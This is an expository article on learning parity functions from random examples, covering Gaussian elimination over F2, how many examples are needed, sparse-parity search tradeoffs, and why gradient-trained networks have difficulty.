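# Learning parity functions from random examples: how many are needed, and why gradient training struggles

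## What a parity function is and what it means to learn one

A parity function counts the ones in certain fixed positions of a bit string and returns 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. Engineers have long used parity to detect transmission errors. The sender appends a bit that makes the total number of ones even, so a single flipped bit makes it odd. In machine learning, the task is to work out the unknown positions from labeled examples. Linear algebra does this quickly when the labels contain no errors. Neural networks trained by gradient descent mostly fail unless only a few positions matter, and this gap has made parity a standard test of what this kind of training can learn.

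Write n for the number of input bits, S for the hidden set of positions and k for the size of S. The secret s is a vector of n bits with a 1 at each position that belongs to S. The label of an input x is the dot product of s and x modulo 2:

label(x) = s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + sₙxₙ (mod 2)

If n = 6 and S = {1, 3, 4}, then s = 101100. The input 110101 has ones at positions 1 and 4 and a zero at position 3, so the count is 2 and the label is 0. Flipping bit 3 changes the label to 1, while flipping bit 2, 5 or 6 leaves it at 0. Addition modulo 2 is the same operation as exclusive-or (1 + 1 = 0), and the values 0 and 1 with this addition and ordinary multiplication form the field F2.

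There are 2ⁿ parity functions on n bits, one for each secret, including the all-zero secret, whose label is always 0. A parity that depends on k bits is called k-sparse when k is much smaller than n, though *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) calls k the degree and reserves "sparse" for a k that stays constant as n grows. Experimenters find it useful to vary both n and k. For example, *Sometimes less is more* (2026), a study of which features networks learn first, makes a feature harder to learn by enlarging the block of inputs that contains its few relevant bits.

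### Bits and signs

Papers on neural networks mostly write the same functions with the values +1 and −1. The translation sends a bit b to (−1)^b, so 0 becomes +1 and 1 becomes −1. To go back from a sign z, compute b = (1 − z)/2. Since (−1)^a · (−1)^b = (−1)^(a+b), exclusive-or turns into multiplication, and the parity function becomes a product:

χ_S(x) = the product of xᵢ over all i in S

The input 110101 from above becomes (−1, −1, +1, −1, +1, −1). The product of its entries in positions 1, 3 and 4 is (−1)(+1)(−1) = +1, which stands for the bit 0, as before.

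*Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) uses bits, which suit linear algebra, and *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses signs, which suit averages. In the standard textbook, *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, O'Donnell admits that sending 1 to −1 is unnatural from a logical standpoint. The choice of sign matters in practice, because if a data set codes 1 as +1 and 0 as −1 throughout, the product over S equals the label when k is odd and its negative when k is even.

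### The learning task

The learner receives m examples, each consisting of an input x, drawn uniformly from the 2ⁿ possible n-bit strings, and its label under the secret parity function. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) define the sparse version as recovering S, chosen at random from all sets of k positions. They count a training run as a success when the model correctly labels at least a fraction 1 − ε of fresh inputs. Fresh inputs are needed because a lookup table could label every training example correctly while doing no better than chance on other inputs.

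The learning method also must not have the secret built into it. As Shoshani and Shamir (2025) point out in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, any single fixed function is trivial to "learn", because a program can return that function whatever the data. So a claim that a method learns parities has to be about how well it works across many possible secrets, or about a method that nobody has tailored to the answer.

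A learner can predict labels well without recovering the secret set S, and this is clearest when inputs are not uniform. Suppose bit 3 is 0 in every input. Then the learner cannot tell from the data whether position 3 belongs to S, but if it gets the rest of S right, it still predicts every label correctly. PAC (probably approximately correct) learning requires only good prediction: for any distribution of inputs, the learner must, with high probability, output a rule with small error on that same distribution. Under uniform inputs, prediction and recovery are much closer, because any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. This property also explains most of the difficulty of learning parity.

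### Two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs

Two parity functions with different secrets s and t disagree on exactly half of the 2ⁿ inputs. They disagree on an input x exactly when s·x + t·x = 1 modulo 2, that is, when (s + t)·x = 1. Let i be a position where s and t differ. Then s + t has a 1 at position i, so flipping bit i of x changes the value of (s + t)·x. If we pair each input with the one that differs from it only in bit i, the parities disagree on exactly one input in each pair, which gives 2ⁿ⁻¹ disagreements in total.

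The argument is shorter when bits are written as ±1. O'Donnell multiplies the two parities together. Every position that S and T share contributes xᵢ² = 1, so the product is the parity on the positions that belong to just one of the sets. This parity is a product of independent fair signs, each with average 0, so its average is also 0. The average product of two ±1 functions is their correlation, which equals 1 minus twice the fraction of inputs on which they disagree. A correlation of 0 therefore means that the two parities disagree on half the inputs.

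The table shows the whole pattern for n = 3. Each column is one of the eight parities, headed by its set S, and the last row counts the inputs on which that column differs from the column for {1,2}.

| Input | ∅ | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | {1,2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
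| 011 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 111 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Differs from {1,2} | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A learner that has found only some of the positions in S predicts no better than one that has found none. If S = {1, …, 10} and the learner has found nine of the ten positions, its predictions are still right only half the time. If the rule instead returned the sum of the same ten bits, a guess that left one out would be off by at most 1, and a learner could improve its guess one bit at a time. Barak and colleagues note that, with parity, the accuracy of a guess doesn't show which of its positions are correct until all of them are.

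Checking how each input bit correlates with the label, the usual first look at a data set, fails for the same reason. A single bit is itself a parity, the one over the set {i}, so when k is at least 2, every bit has correlation 0 with the label. A table of these correlations would show only sampling noise. The parity of any pair of bits also has correlation 0 with the label when k is 3, as does the parity of any proper subset of S in general.

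Each individual example gives one equation about the secret, and unless its input is all zeros, it contradicts exactly half of the 2ⁿ possible secrets. This information vanishes only when a learner averages over many examples to measure how accurate a wrong guess is.

Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a trained model can be right on more than 75% of inputs for at most one parity. If it were that accurate for two, they would agree with each other on more than half of all inputs. A model with this accuracy therefore determines a single secret, even if nobody can read it off the weights.

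O'Donnell (2021) gives a procedure that extracts the labels of that parity exactly. It uses the linearity of parity functions, which means that the label of x + y is the label of x plus the label of y, with all additions modulo 2. The procedure finds the true label of x by choosing a random string y, running the model on y and on x + y, and adding the two outputs. Each of those strings is uniformly random by itself, so if the model errs on a fraction ε of inputs, the sum is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε. This holds for every x, including those on which the model itself is wrong. If x has a single 1, at position i, its true label is sᵢ, one bit of the secret. For a model with 95% accuracy on 100 input bits, 15 such trials per position and a majority vote recover the entire secret with probability above 99%, using 3,000 queries. The procedure requires choosing the model's inputs,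 so it cannot be run on a fixed set of random examples.

### Networks, and how training adjusts them

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The simplest kind relevant here has one hidden layer of units. Each unit multiplies the inputs by its own weights, sums the results, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function. The most common is the ReLU, which keeps positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units' values, and its sign is the predicted label. The width is the number of hidden units. Deeper networks feed the values of one layer into the next.

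A loss measures how badly the outputs fit the labels. With label y and output N(x), the squared loss is (N(x) − y)² and the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − y·N(x)), which is 0 when the output has the right sign and a magnitude of at least 1. Training lowers the average loss over examples instead of optimizing accuracy directly, because a tiny change in the weights almost never flips a predicted label, so accuracy can't be used to tell which way to adjust them.

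The gradient lists the slope of the loss for each weight, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone grew slightly. Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. Because the loss is an average over examples, the gradient is an average too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) uses this fact to connect training with the limits of any method that works from averages.

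Averaging the gradient over every possible input at every step would be far too slow. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) starts from random weights and updates them at each step using the gradient on a small random batch of examples. This gradient is a noisy estimate of the full one, and larger batches make it less noisy. Barak and colleagues tried batches of 1 to 1,024 examples, and in their main experiments they drew new examples for every batch. Practitioners more often go through a fixed set of m examples many times, so the network may fit those examples without learning the rule.

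### Representing a parity is easy

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made parity a test for learning machines in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. They studied machines that take a weighted vote among simple detectors, and proved that such a machine can compute the parity of all its inputs only if at least one detector connects to every input. The theorem limits what machines without such a detector can represent, whatever their weights.

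Hidden units that connect to all the inputs remove that obstacle cheaply. A parity depends only on c, the number of ones in the hidden positions, and a few ReLU units can build a zigzag in c. For k = 2, three units suffice:

N(x) = max(0, 2c + 1) − 4·max(0, 2c − 1) + 8·max(0, 2c − 3)

At c = 0 the output is 1, at c = 1 it is 3 − 4 = −1, and at c = 2 it is 5 − 12 + 8 = 1. These outputs are exclusive-or written in signs. Shoshani and Shamir prove more generally that k + 1 hidden units can represent any parity on k positions exactly, with weights of modest size. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) instead represents the parity of all n bits with a tree of n − 1 identical nodes, each computing the exclusive-or of two values.

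The hard part is finding such weights. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained a network with one hidden layer of 10n ReLU units, more than enough to represent every parity on n bits. They drew the secrets uniformly at random. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as n grew, and around n = 30 the network did no better than chance in any reasonable time.

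### Three questions to keep apart

The first question about parity data, or about a model that may have learned a parity, is whether the examples determine the rule. Ten examples are not enough when n = 30. Each example at best halves the set of 2³⁰ possible secrets, so at least 2²⁰ of them, about a million, fit the data equally well. Without outside knowledge, such as a bound on k, no method can do better than guess among them.

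When all the labels are correct, Gaussian elimination finds the rule quickly. This is the school method for solving simultaneous equations, carried out modulo 2. If some labels are wrong, the examples can still single out one rule, but nobody knows a fast way to compute it.

A separate question is whether gradient training finds the rule. The network that stayed at chance around n = 30 faced a problem that elimination solves almost instantly on a laptop, so its failure is not evidence that there were too few examples or that the problem was too hard. A model stuck at 50% on fresh inputs looks the same whether it had too few examples, no fast algorithm exists, or its training method cannot find a rule that other methods can.

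## Recovering the rule by solving linear equations

The label is linear in the secret as well as in the input, so each labeled example gives one linear equation over F2 in the n unknown bits of s. The equation includes the bits of s at the positions where the input has a 1, so if the input 0110 has label 1, then s₂ + s₃ = 1. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, notes that examples labeled by a parity function always form a consistent system, and that Gaussian elimination then finds a parity function that fits them all in polynomial time.

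Elimination is easier over F2 than over ordinary numbers because there are no fractions or rounding errors. Subtraction is also the same as addition, since any row added to itself gives zero, so the only operation is the exclusive-or of two rows.

### The elimination procedure

1. Write each example as a row of n + 1 bits, the input followed by the label. Keep a list of stored rows, empty at first. Each stored row has a pivot, which is a column where it has a 1 and every other stored row has a 0.
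2. Take the next example's row. For each stored row, check whether the new row has a 1 in the stored row's pivot column. If it does, add the stored row to the new one.
3. If the first n bits of the result are all 0, look at the last bit. A 0 there means that the example follows from earlier ones, so discard it. A 1 means that the equations contradict each other, so stop.
4. Otherwise, take the leftmost 1 as the new row's pivot. Add the new row to every stored row that has a 1 in that column, then store it.
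5. When the examples run out, count the stored rows. Their number is the rank r of the inputs. If r = n, the last bits of the rows, in the order of their pivots, are the secret. If r is smaller, the n − r columns without a pivot are free variables. Choose any values for those bits of the secret, and each stored row then gives the bit at its own pivot.

Step 2 adds at most n stored rows to each of the m examples, and each addition takes n + 1 bit operations, so the step takes at most about mn² bit operations. Step 4 runs at most n times and takes at most about n³ more bit operations. With n = 1,000 and m = 1,010, the total is at most about two billion. Processors handle 64 bits at once, so a laptop can do this in a fraction of a second.

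### A worked example

For n = 4 and the secret 1011, the label is x₁ + x₃ + x₄. The table shows the procedure applied to five examples, one after another. The last bit in each row, after the space, is the label.

| Example | After step 2 | Outcome | Stored rows afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 1 | 1100 1 | pivot in column 1 | 1100 1 |
| 0110 1 | 0110 1 | pivot in column 2 | 1010 0, 0110 1 |
| 0011 0 | 0011 0 | pivot in column 3 | 1001 0, 0101 1, 0011 0 |
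| 1111 1 | 0000 0 | discarded | no change |
| 1000 1 | 0001 1 | pivot in column 4 | 1000 1, 0100 0, 0010 1, 0001 1 |

The fourth example adds no information because it is the sum of the first and the third: 1100 + 0011 = 1111, and their labels add up to 1 + 0 = 1. The stored rows now give s₁ + s₄ = 0, s₂ + s₄ = 1 and s₃ + s₄ = 0, which leaves s₄ free. The secrets 0100 (with s₄ = 0) and 1011 (with s₄ = 1) both fit all four examples.

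These two candidates differ in every position, so they agree on the eight inputs with an even number of ones and disagree on the eight with an odd number. All four examples so far have an even number of ones, so they cannot separate the candidates, and neither can the remaining even inputs. The fifth example, 1000, has an odd number of ones. Its label of 1 rules out 0100 and leaves 1011, while a label of 0 would have left 0100.

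### Which labels the data determine

The examples determine the label of every input in their span and leave the label of every other input open.

If an input lies in the span of the examples, it is a sum of some of them, and because parity functions are linear, its label is the sum of their labels. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, points out that a learner can therefore compute the label without solving for the secret. This works only if every label in the sum is correct, so the method breaks down under noise.

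Now suppose x lies outside the span. Then, by linear algebra, there is a vector t whose dot product is 0 with every example input and 1 with x. If a secret s fits the data, so does s + t, and the two give x opposite labels. Adding t pairs off all the secrets that fit, so exactly half of them label x with 0 and half with 1. A learner with no other information about the secret can only guess the label of x.

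Each independent example halves the number of candidate secrets, so 2ⁿ⁻ʳ remain when the system of equations has rank r. A redundant example leaves the number unchanged, and a contradictory one reduces it to zero.

If the training inputs have rank below n, step 2 separates the held-out test inputs whose labels the training data determine from those whose labels they don't. A trained model may be right on every test input of the first kind and at chance on the rest, even though it has learned everything the training data contain about the rule.

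### Free variables

The best way to remove free variables is to label inputs outside the span of those already labeled. Each such label removes one free variable, so n − r well-chosen labels remove them all. Step 2 identifies such inputs before they are labeled.

If no more labels are available, the correct output is the whole set of remaining candidates. A bit of the secret is already certain if it is at a pivot and its stored row has no 1 in any free column. In the worked case, no single bit was certain after four examples, but the data fixed sums such as s₁ + s₂ = 1.

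Many programs set all free variables to 0 and return the result as if it were the only solution. In the worked example this gives 0100, which is wrong. The convention also does not reliably find small sets. *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms* warns that elimination may return a solution with as many as min(m, n) ones even when a secret with at most k ones fits the data. Outside knowledge about k can help choose among the candidates. Someone who knew that k = 3 could have picked 1011 after four examples, but simply preferring the smallest set would have led to the wrong answer, 0100.

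If the secret is not all zeros, a data set that contains only examples with label 0 always leaves a free variable. Every input has dot product 0 with the secret, so the rank is at most n − 1, and the all-zero secret fits the data as well as the true one does.

### Contradictions

A row with n zeros followed by a 1 represents the equation 0 = 1, so no parity function fits all the examples. If the true rule is a parity, an odd number of the labels combined to form that row are wrong, but the row does not show which ones.

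The rule may also be a parity with its output flipped. This happens when a data set uses the wrong sign convention and k is even. We can test for it by appending a constant 1 to every input and running elimination again with n + 1 unknowns. The extra unknown comes out as 1 if the labels are flipped. If all five labels in the worked example were reversed, the first, third and fourth inputs would still add up to 0000, but their labels would add up to 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, a contradiction. With the constant appended, the same three rows add up to 00001 with label 1, so the extra unknown is 1.

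Finding no contradictions among the equations is evidence that the rule is a parity only if some of the examples are redundant. Of the 2ᵐ ways to label m inputs of rank r, exactly 2ʳ agree with some parity, so some parity fits uniformly random labels with probability 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁻ʳ⁾. This probability is below one in a million when 20 of the examples are redundant (m − r = 20). When none are redundant, some parity fits every possible labeling.

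### Learning one example at a time

Elimination also works when inputs arrive one by one and the learner must predict each label before seeing it. If the new input lies in the span of the earlier ones, the learner finds earlier inputs that sum to it modulo 2 and adds their labels the same way, which is certain to give the right answer. Otherwise it guesses, sees the true label and stores the new input with its label.

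The learner can err only on inputs outside the span, and each such input raises the rank by 1. The rank never exceeds n, so the learner makes at most n mistakes, however long the sequence is and even if an adversary chooses it. In the worked example, a learner that guesses 0 whenever it is unsure errs on 1100, 0110 and 1000, and never again after that. It guesses 0011 correctly and deduces the label of 1111.

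No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than n mistakes. An adversary can present the n inputs that contain exactly one 1 and give each the opposite of the label the learner predicts, because some parity function fits any set of labels on those inputs.

Buhrman, García-Soriano and Matsliah, in *Learning Parities in the Mistake-Bound Model*, call this method the trivial algorithm and compare it with the halving algorithm, which keeps a list of all remaining candidates and predicts by majority vote. Every mistake removes at least half the list, so with 2ⁿ parities the halving algorithm also makes at most n mistakes. The vote is unanimous when a new example lies in the span of earlier ones and tied otherwise, so elimination can compute the outcome without listing exponentially many candidates.

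In *On Learning Ring-Sum-Expansions*, Fischer and Simon (1990) studied rules that add products of input bits modulo 2, such as x₁x₂ + x₃. They showed that such rules are learnable when each product has at most a fixed number of factors, and gave online algorithms that make the fewest possible mistakes in the worst case. Servedio describes the technique as treating every product as an additional input bit, which turns the rule into an ordinary parity. With 20 input bits and products of at most two, the linear system has 20 + 190 = 210 columns. In *Learning Integer Lattices*, Helmbold, Sloan and Warmuth (1990) worked with sequences of integers instead of bits. Their learner predicts whether each sequence belongs to a hidden lattice, a set closed under addition and subtraction, and the length of the sequences and the largest integer in them determine a bound on its mistakes. Parity fits this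 setting because the integer inputs whose dot product with s is even form a lattice. Servedio credits both groups with the result on products of bits.

### Good predictions without a unique solution

A parity that fits enough examples also predicts well on new inputs from the same distribution, whatever that distribution is. It can err only on inputs outside the span of the examples. Adding examples never shrinks the span, so the probability that the next input falls outside it never increases. Each input that falls outside raises the rank by 1, which can happen at most n times. Over m + 1 draws, these probabilities therefore add up to at most n. The last probability is the smallest, so it is at most n/(m + 1). With n = 100 and m = 1,999, any parity that fits the data errs on at most 5% of new inputs, averaged over possible samples.

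The argument holds even if the examples never span the whole space. If only even-weight inputs occur in the worked example, the rank never rises above 3 and 0100 is never ruled out, but it labels all of those inputs correctly. The guarantee no longer applies if the distribution changes, since 0100 is wrong on every odd-weight input.

Servedio gives a general bound that replaces the average with a stated level of confidence. A parity with error above ε fits m independent examples by luck with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. There are at most 2ⁿ such parities, so the chance that any of them survives is at most 2ⁿ(1 − ε)ᵐ. To push this below δ it is enough to have

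m = (n ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples. For n = 100, an error of at most 5% and a confidence of 99%, that is 1,479 examples. The bound covers every parity that fits, so it makes no difference to the guarantee how the learner sets the free variables.

### When two samples give different answers

Elimination returns the true secret when the sample spans the space, as slightly more than n uniform inputs usually do. If some inputs are rare, one sample may contain a rare input that another lacks. The two samples can then have different spans and different free variables, so elimination may return different secrets.

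The first efficient algorithm to avoid this for every input distribution was published in February 2026. It is replicable, meaning that two runs on independent samples, using the same internal random choices, return the same parity with probability at least 1 − ρ. Earlier efficient methods worked only for restricted distributions or for tasks that can be solved from averages over examples, which parity cannot. *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) covers parities for input distributions far from uniform.

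The new algorithm ignores directions that too few examples support. It treats each example and its label as a row, removes the largest set of linearly independent rows it can, and repeats until no rows are left. Each set's span lies within the previous one's, so at most n + 1 different spans occur. Rare rows run out after a few passes, so later sets contain only more common ones. The algorithm counts how many sets have each span, draws a random threshold, and keeps the largest span whose count reaches the threshold. It then drops the examples outside that span, solves the remaining equations, and picks one of the solutions at random.

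Two runs usually agree because the counts are stable. Replacing one example changes any count by at most 1, and the counts from two independent samples typically differ by on the order of √m. The threshold comes from a range about 4n/ρ times as wide as the largest likely difference, so it seldom falls between the two counts for the same span. When it falls outside that gap, both runs keep the same span. The set of solutions depends only on that span, so the shared random choice picks the same parity in both.

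The developers tested the algorithm with n = 20 on inputs that contain at most a single 1, which was in position i with probability 2⁻ⁱ. Among 1,000 such inputs, a 1 in position 10 appears about once on average, so its presence in a sample is largely luck. Across 100 pairs of runs, plain elimination returned the same parity in both runs only 20% to 30% of the time, though its test accuracy was close to 100%. The replicable algorithm did so about 90% of the time at the larger sample sizes, with an accuracy of about 88% at m = 1,000. It is less accurate because it discards rare examples that elimination uses.

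The guarantee requires far more data. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of examples grows as n⁶/(ρ²ε²) and the running time as m²n³. Both are polynomial, but for n = 20, ρ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the first exceeds two trillion. The experiment used at most 1,000 examples and a threshold scaled down to match, so its 90% agreement is encouraging but not covered by the theorem.

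## Counting the examples needed

Elimination returns the true secret once the inputs have rank n. With correct labels and uniform inputs, the number of examples needed depends only on how many random n-bit strings it takes to span the whole space. On average this takes fewer than n + 2 strings, and n + 20 are almost always enough. A learner who knows that the secret is sparse can learn it from far fewer examples, but only with a long search. A learner with too little memory may need exponentially many examples.

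### The chance that the inputs span the space

Write the m inputs as the rows of a table with n columns. The rows span the n-dimensional space exactly when the n columns are linearly independent, because row rank equals column rank. Each column is a uniformly random string of m bits. If the first i columns are independent, their span contains 2^i of the 2^m possible columns, so the next column falls outside it with probability 1 − 2^(i−m). Multiplying over all the columns gives

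P(the inputs span) = the product of (1 − 2^(i−m)) over i from 0 to n − 1

When m is less than n, the factor for i = m is zero, so the probability is zero. When m = n, the factors are 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, approaching 1 so quickly that the product barely depends on n. Marrero (2016), in *Finding vector-space bases at random*, computes the probability as 0.28907 for n = 10, with a limit of 0.28879 for large n. One more example removes the factor 1/2 from the product, which nearly doubles the probability, and the next removes the factor 3/4.

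| Examples | Probability of spanning (large n) | Probability of failing | Simple bound on failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 0.289 | 0.711 | 1 |
| n + 1 | 0.578 | 0.422 | 0.5 |
| n + 2 | 0.770 | 0.230 | 0.25 |
| n + 3 | 0.880 | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| n + 5 | 0.969 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

The last column is 2^(−c), an upper bound on the probability that m = n + c examples fail to determine the secret s. If the inputs do not span the whole space, some nonzero vector t has dot product 0 with all of them, and s + t then fits the data as well as s does. A given t has dot product 0 with a uniform input half the time, so it has dot product 0 with all m inputs with probability 2^(−m). There are 2ⁿ − 1 nonzero vectors, so the probability that at least one of them does is below 2^(n−m) = 2^(−c). Twenty extra examples bring this probability below one in a million, whatever the value of n.

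In *Fountain codes*, MacKay applies the same bound to sending files over unreliable networks. The sender transmits sums of random subsets of the file's n packets, and the receiver solves for the packets after collecting slightly more than n sums. For a failure probability of δ, MacKay has the receiver collect n + log₂(1/δ) sums.

The inputs must span the space of n-bit strings, but they need not be linearly independent. More than n such strings are never independent, so a sample of n + 20 inputs always contains redundant ones. These provide the consistency check from the previous section.

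The average number of examples needed is the sum of the average waits for each increase in rank. When the inputs so far have rank r, they span 2^r of the 2ⁿ possible strings, so the next input raises the rank with probability 1 − 2^(r−n). The last increase takes 2 examples on average, the one before it 4/3, and the one before that 8/7, while the early ones take barely more than 1. The sum over all n increases is about n + 1.61.

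When a sample of n vectors does not have full rank, adding to it takes far fewer examples than starting over. Marrero considers drawing a new set of n vectors after each failure, which takes 3.46 sets on average. For n = 100 that is 346 examples, against 102 for a learner who keeps adding to the first set. A sample of exactly n inputs has rank n − 1 in 58% of cases and n − 2 in 13%. Counting those with full rank, 99.5% of samples leave at most four candidates.

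All these figures assume uniform inputs. If one bit is 1 in only one input in 10,000, the rank stays below n until an example has a 1 in that position, which takes 10,000 examples on average. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* constructs a worse distribution. For any sample size up to 2^(√n − 1), the chance that two independent samples have the same span shrinks exponentially with √n. When n = 400, that limit is more than half a million examples. The bound on prediction error from the previous section still holds for these distributions.

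### Fewer than n examples

With m < n examples, the rank is at most m, so at least 2^(n−m) secrets fit the data. No method can avoid this limit, even one that chooses its own inputs. Each label is one bit, so m labels can lead a learner to at most 2^m different answers. If the secret is uniform among 2ⁿ possibilities, the learner is right with probability at most 2^(m−n), which is below one in a thousand when it is ten examples short. Since n well-chosen inputs are enough, random inputs require only 1.61 extra examples on average.

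Predicting labels is no easier here than recovering the secret. If the training inputs have rank r, a new uniform input lies in their span with probability 2^(r−n). The best learner labels it correctly in that case and guesses otherwise, so its expected accuracy is (1 + 2^(r−n))/2. This is 75% at rank n − 1, 62.5% at n − 2, 51.6% at n − 5 and 50.05% at n − 10. The best possible test accuracy therefore stays close to chance until the training set has almost n examples, then rises sharply to 100%. For a dense secret, a network trained on 80 examples of 100 bits each cannot do measurably better than chance, so its failure is not evidence against the training method.

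### When few bits matter

Knowing that the secret has exactly k ones cuts the candidates from 2ⁿ to C(n,k), the number of ways to choose k positions out of n. For n = 1,000 and k = 3, that leaves 166,167,000 candidates, or about 2^27.3. By the argument above, 27 labels can single out at most 2²⁷ of these secrets, so no learner with 27 examples succeeds more than 81% of the time.

A few more than log₂ C(n,k) examples are enough. Each uniform example rules out any given wrong candidate with probability 1/2, so after m examples the expected number of wrong candidates left is below C(n,k)/2^m. For n = 1,000 and k = 3, 48 examples bring this below one millionth. Gaussian elimination needs 1,020 examples for the same assurance. Knowing only that k is at most 3 adds half a million candidates to the 166 million, and 48 examples are still enough. In general, log₂ C(n,k) is at most k log₂ n, so for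 fixed k the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of n.

The difficulty is finding the secret. The 48 equations leave at least 2⁹⁵² solutions, and almost certainly only one of them has three ones. Elimination cannot use the condition "at most three ones" because it is not a linear equation.

The m examples form a table with one column for each of the n positions and one for the labels. The label column is the sum, modulo 2, of the k columns in S, so the task is to find k columns with that sum. For n = 1000 and k = 3, a program can try all 166 million triples in about a second, but the number of sets to try grows roughly as n^k.

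Pairing half-size sets reduces this to about n^(k/2). If k is even, S can be split into two halves, A and B, so that the sum of the columns in A equals the sum of the columns in B plus the label column. The program computes the column sum of every set of k/2 positions and stores it in a table. It then adds the label column to each sum and looks up the result. A match gives both halves. Bhattacharyya, Gadekar and Rajgopal (2015), in *On learning k-parities with and without noise*, credit an algorithm with this running time to Spielman and describe it as the fastest known that uses only on the order of k log n examples.

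The table is for n = 1,000. The third column is the sample size that keeps the chance of a second fitting set below one in a million.

| k | Sets of k positions | Examples | Sets of k/2 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | 39 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 4.1 × 10¹⁰ | 56 | 499,500 |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 71 | 1.7 × 10⁸ |
| 8 | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 | 4.1 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 2.6 × 10²³ | 98 | 8.3 × 10¹² |

At a billion sets per second, trying every set of size k takes 16 days for k = 6 and about 8 million years for k = 10. Using sets of half that size takes a fraction of a second for k = 6 and a few hours for k = 10, but for k = 10 storing the column sums alone takes about 100 terabytes.

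### Trading examples for time

A method is attribute-efficient if it runs in time polynomial in n and the number of examples it uses is polynomial in the size of the rule's description, here about k log n bits. Elimination is fast enough but uses too many examples. Search uses few enough examples but is too slow when k grows with n.

*Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms* gives a polynomial-time method that needs fewer than n examples. The learner picks a random set of n^(1−1/k) positions, assumes the secret is 0 everywhere else, and runs elimination on the chosen positions. If the set contains all of S, the equations have a solution. If not, they usually have none, and the learner picks a new set. Each member of S is in the set with probability n^(−1/k), so the set contains all k members with probability about 1/n, and the learner needs about n attempts on average.

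The theorem gives a sample size of order n^(1−1/k) log n for any input distribution. The log n factor comes from ruling out every wrong parity on n^(1−1/k) positions, including those in sets that the learner never tries. When inputs are uniform, we can count only the sets it tries. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, the learner keeps 501 positions in each attempt, and about one attempt in 1,050 keeps all of S. The probability that some 14,500 attempts all miss S is one in a million, and with 535 examples, the chance that a wrong parity fits the examples in any of those attempts is equally low.

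The saving shrinks as k grows. The learner keeps 10% of the positions when k = 3, 50% when k = 10 and 71% when k = 20. Once k exceeds log₂ n, the method saves less than half the examples.

Buhrman and colleagues found a more flexible tradeoff between examples and computation. They divide the positions into t blocks of about n/t each. The k members of S lie in at most k blocks, so the learner can run elimination on every choice of k blocks. This takes C(t,k) eliminations and on the order of kn/t + log C(t,k) examples. A larger t requires fewer examples but more computation. The next table compares the options for n = 1,000 and k = 10, with uniform inputs and a failure probability of about one in a million from each source of error.

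| Method | Examples | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every set | 98 | 2.6 × 10²³ sets |
| Pairing half-size sets | 98 | 8.3 × 10¹² sets, all stored |
| Every choice of 10 blocks out of 40 | 300 | 8.5 × 10⁸ eliminations with 250 unknowns |
| Random sets of 501 positions | 535 | 14,500 eliminations with 501 unknowns |
| Plain elimination | 1,020 | one elimination with 1,000 unknowns |

Bhattacharyya and colleagues made the block method about e^(k/4) times faster, with the same number of examples up to a constant factor. They use smaller blocks and take them in groups whose size is larger than k by a constant factor. Each elimination then covers many choices of k blocks, so a random collection of these groups covers every choice with fewer eliminations. The method is about 12 times faster at k = 10 and more than 20,000 times faster at k = 40, though the proof applies only when n is much larger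 than t and t is much larger than k. When they wrote in 2015, it was still unknown whether any polynomial-time method could work with a number of examples polynomial in k log n.

The search for sparse secrets is hard only because the examples arrive at random. A learner that can choose its inputs can find S with few queries. It tries random inputs until one has label 1, which takes two tries on average. That input has an odd number of ones inside S. If the learner divides all the input's ones into two groups and makes a new input from each, exactly one of the new inputs has label 1, so the learner needs to query only one of them. It keeps dividing the group with label 1 until a single position is left, which belongs to S. For n = 1,000, finding each member of S takes about 11 queries, so finding three takes about 33, close to the minimum of 28.

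### Memory

Elimination also has to store its equations. With r rows in reduced form, only the entries outside the pivot columns need storing, which takes about r(n − r) bits. This peaks at n²/4 bits when r is half of n, or 31 kilobytes for n = 1,000. A learner can instead use little more than n bits by storing one candidate secret, testing it on new examples, and moving to the next candidate as soon as it predicts a label wrongly. Ruling out a wrong candidate takes only two examples on average, but there are so many candidates that the search takes about 2ⁿ examples, or 10³⁰ for n = 100.

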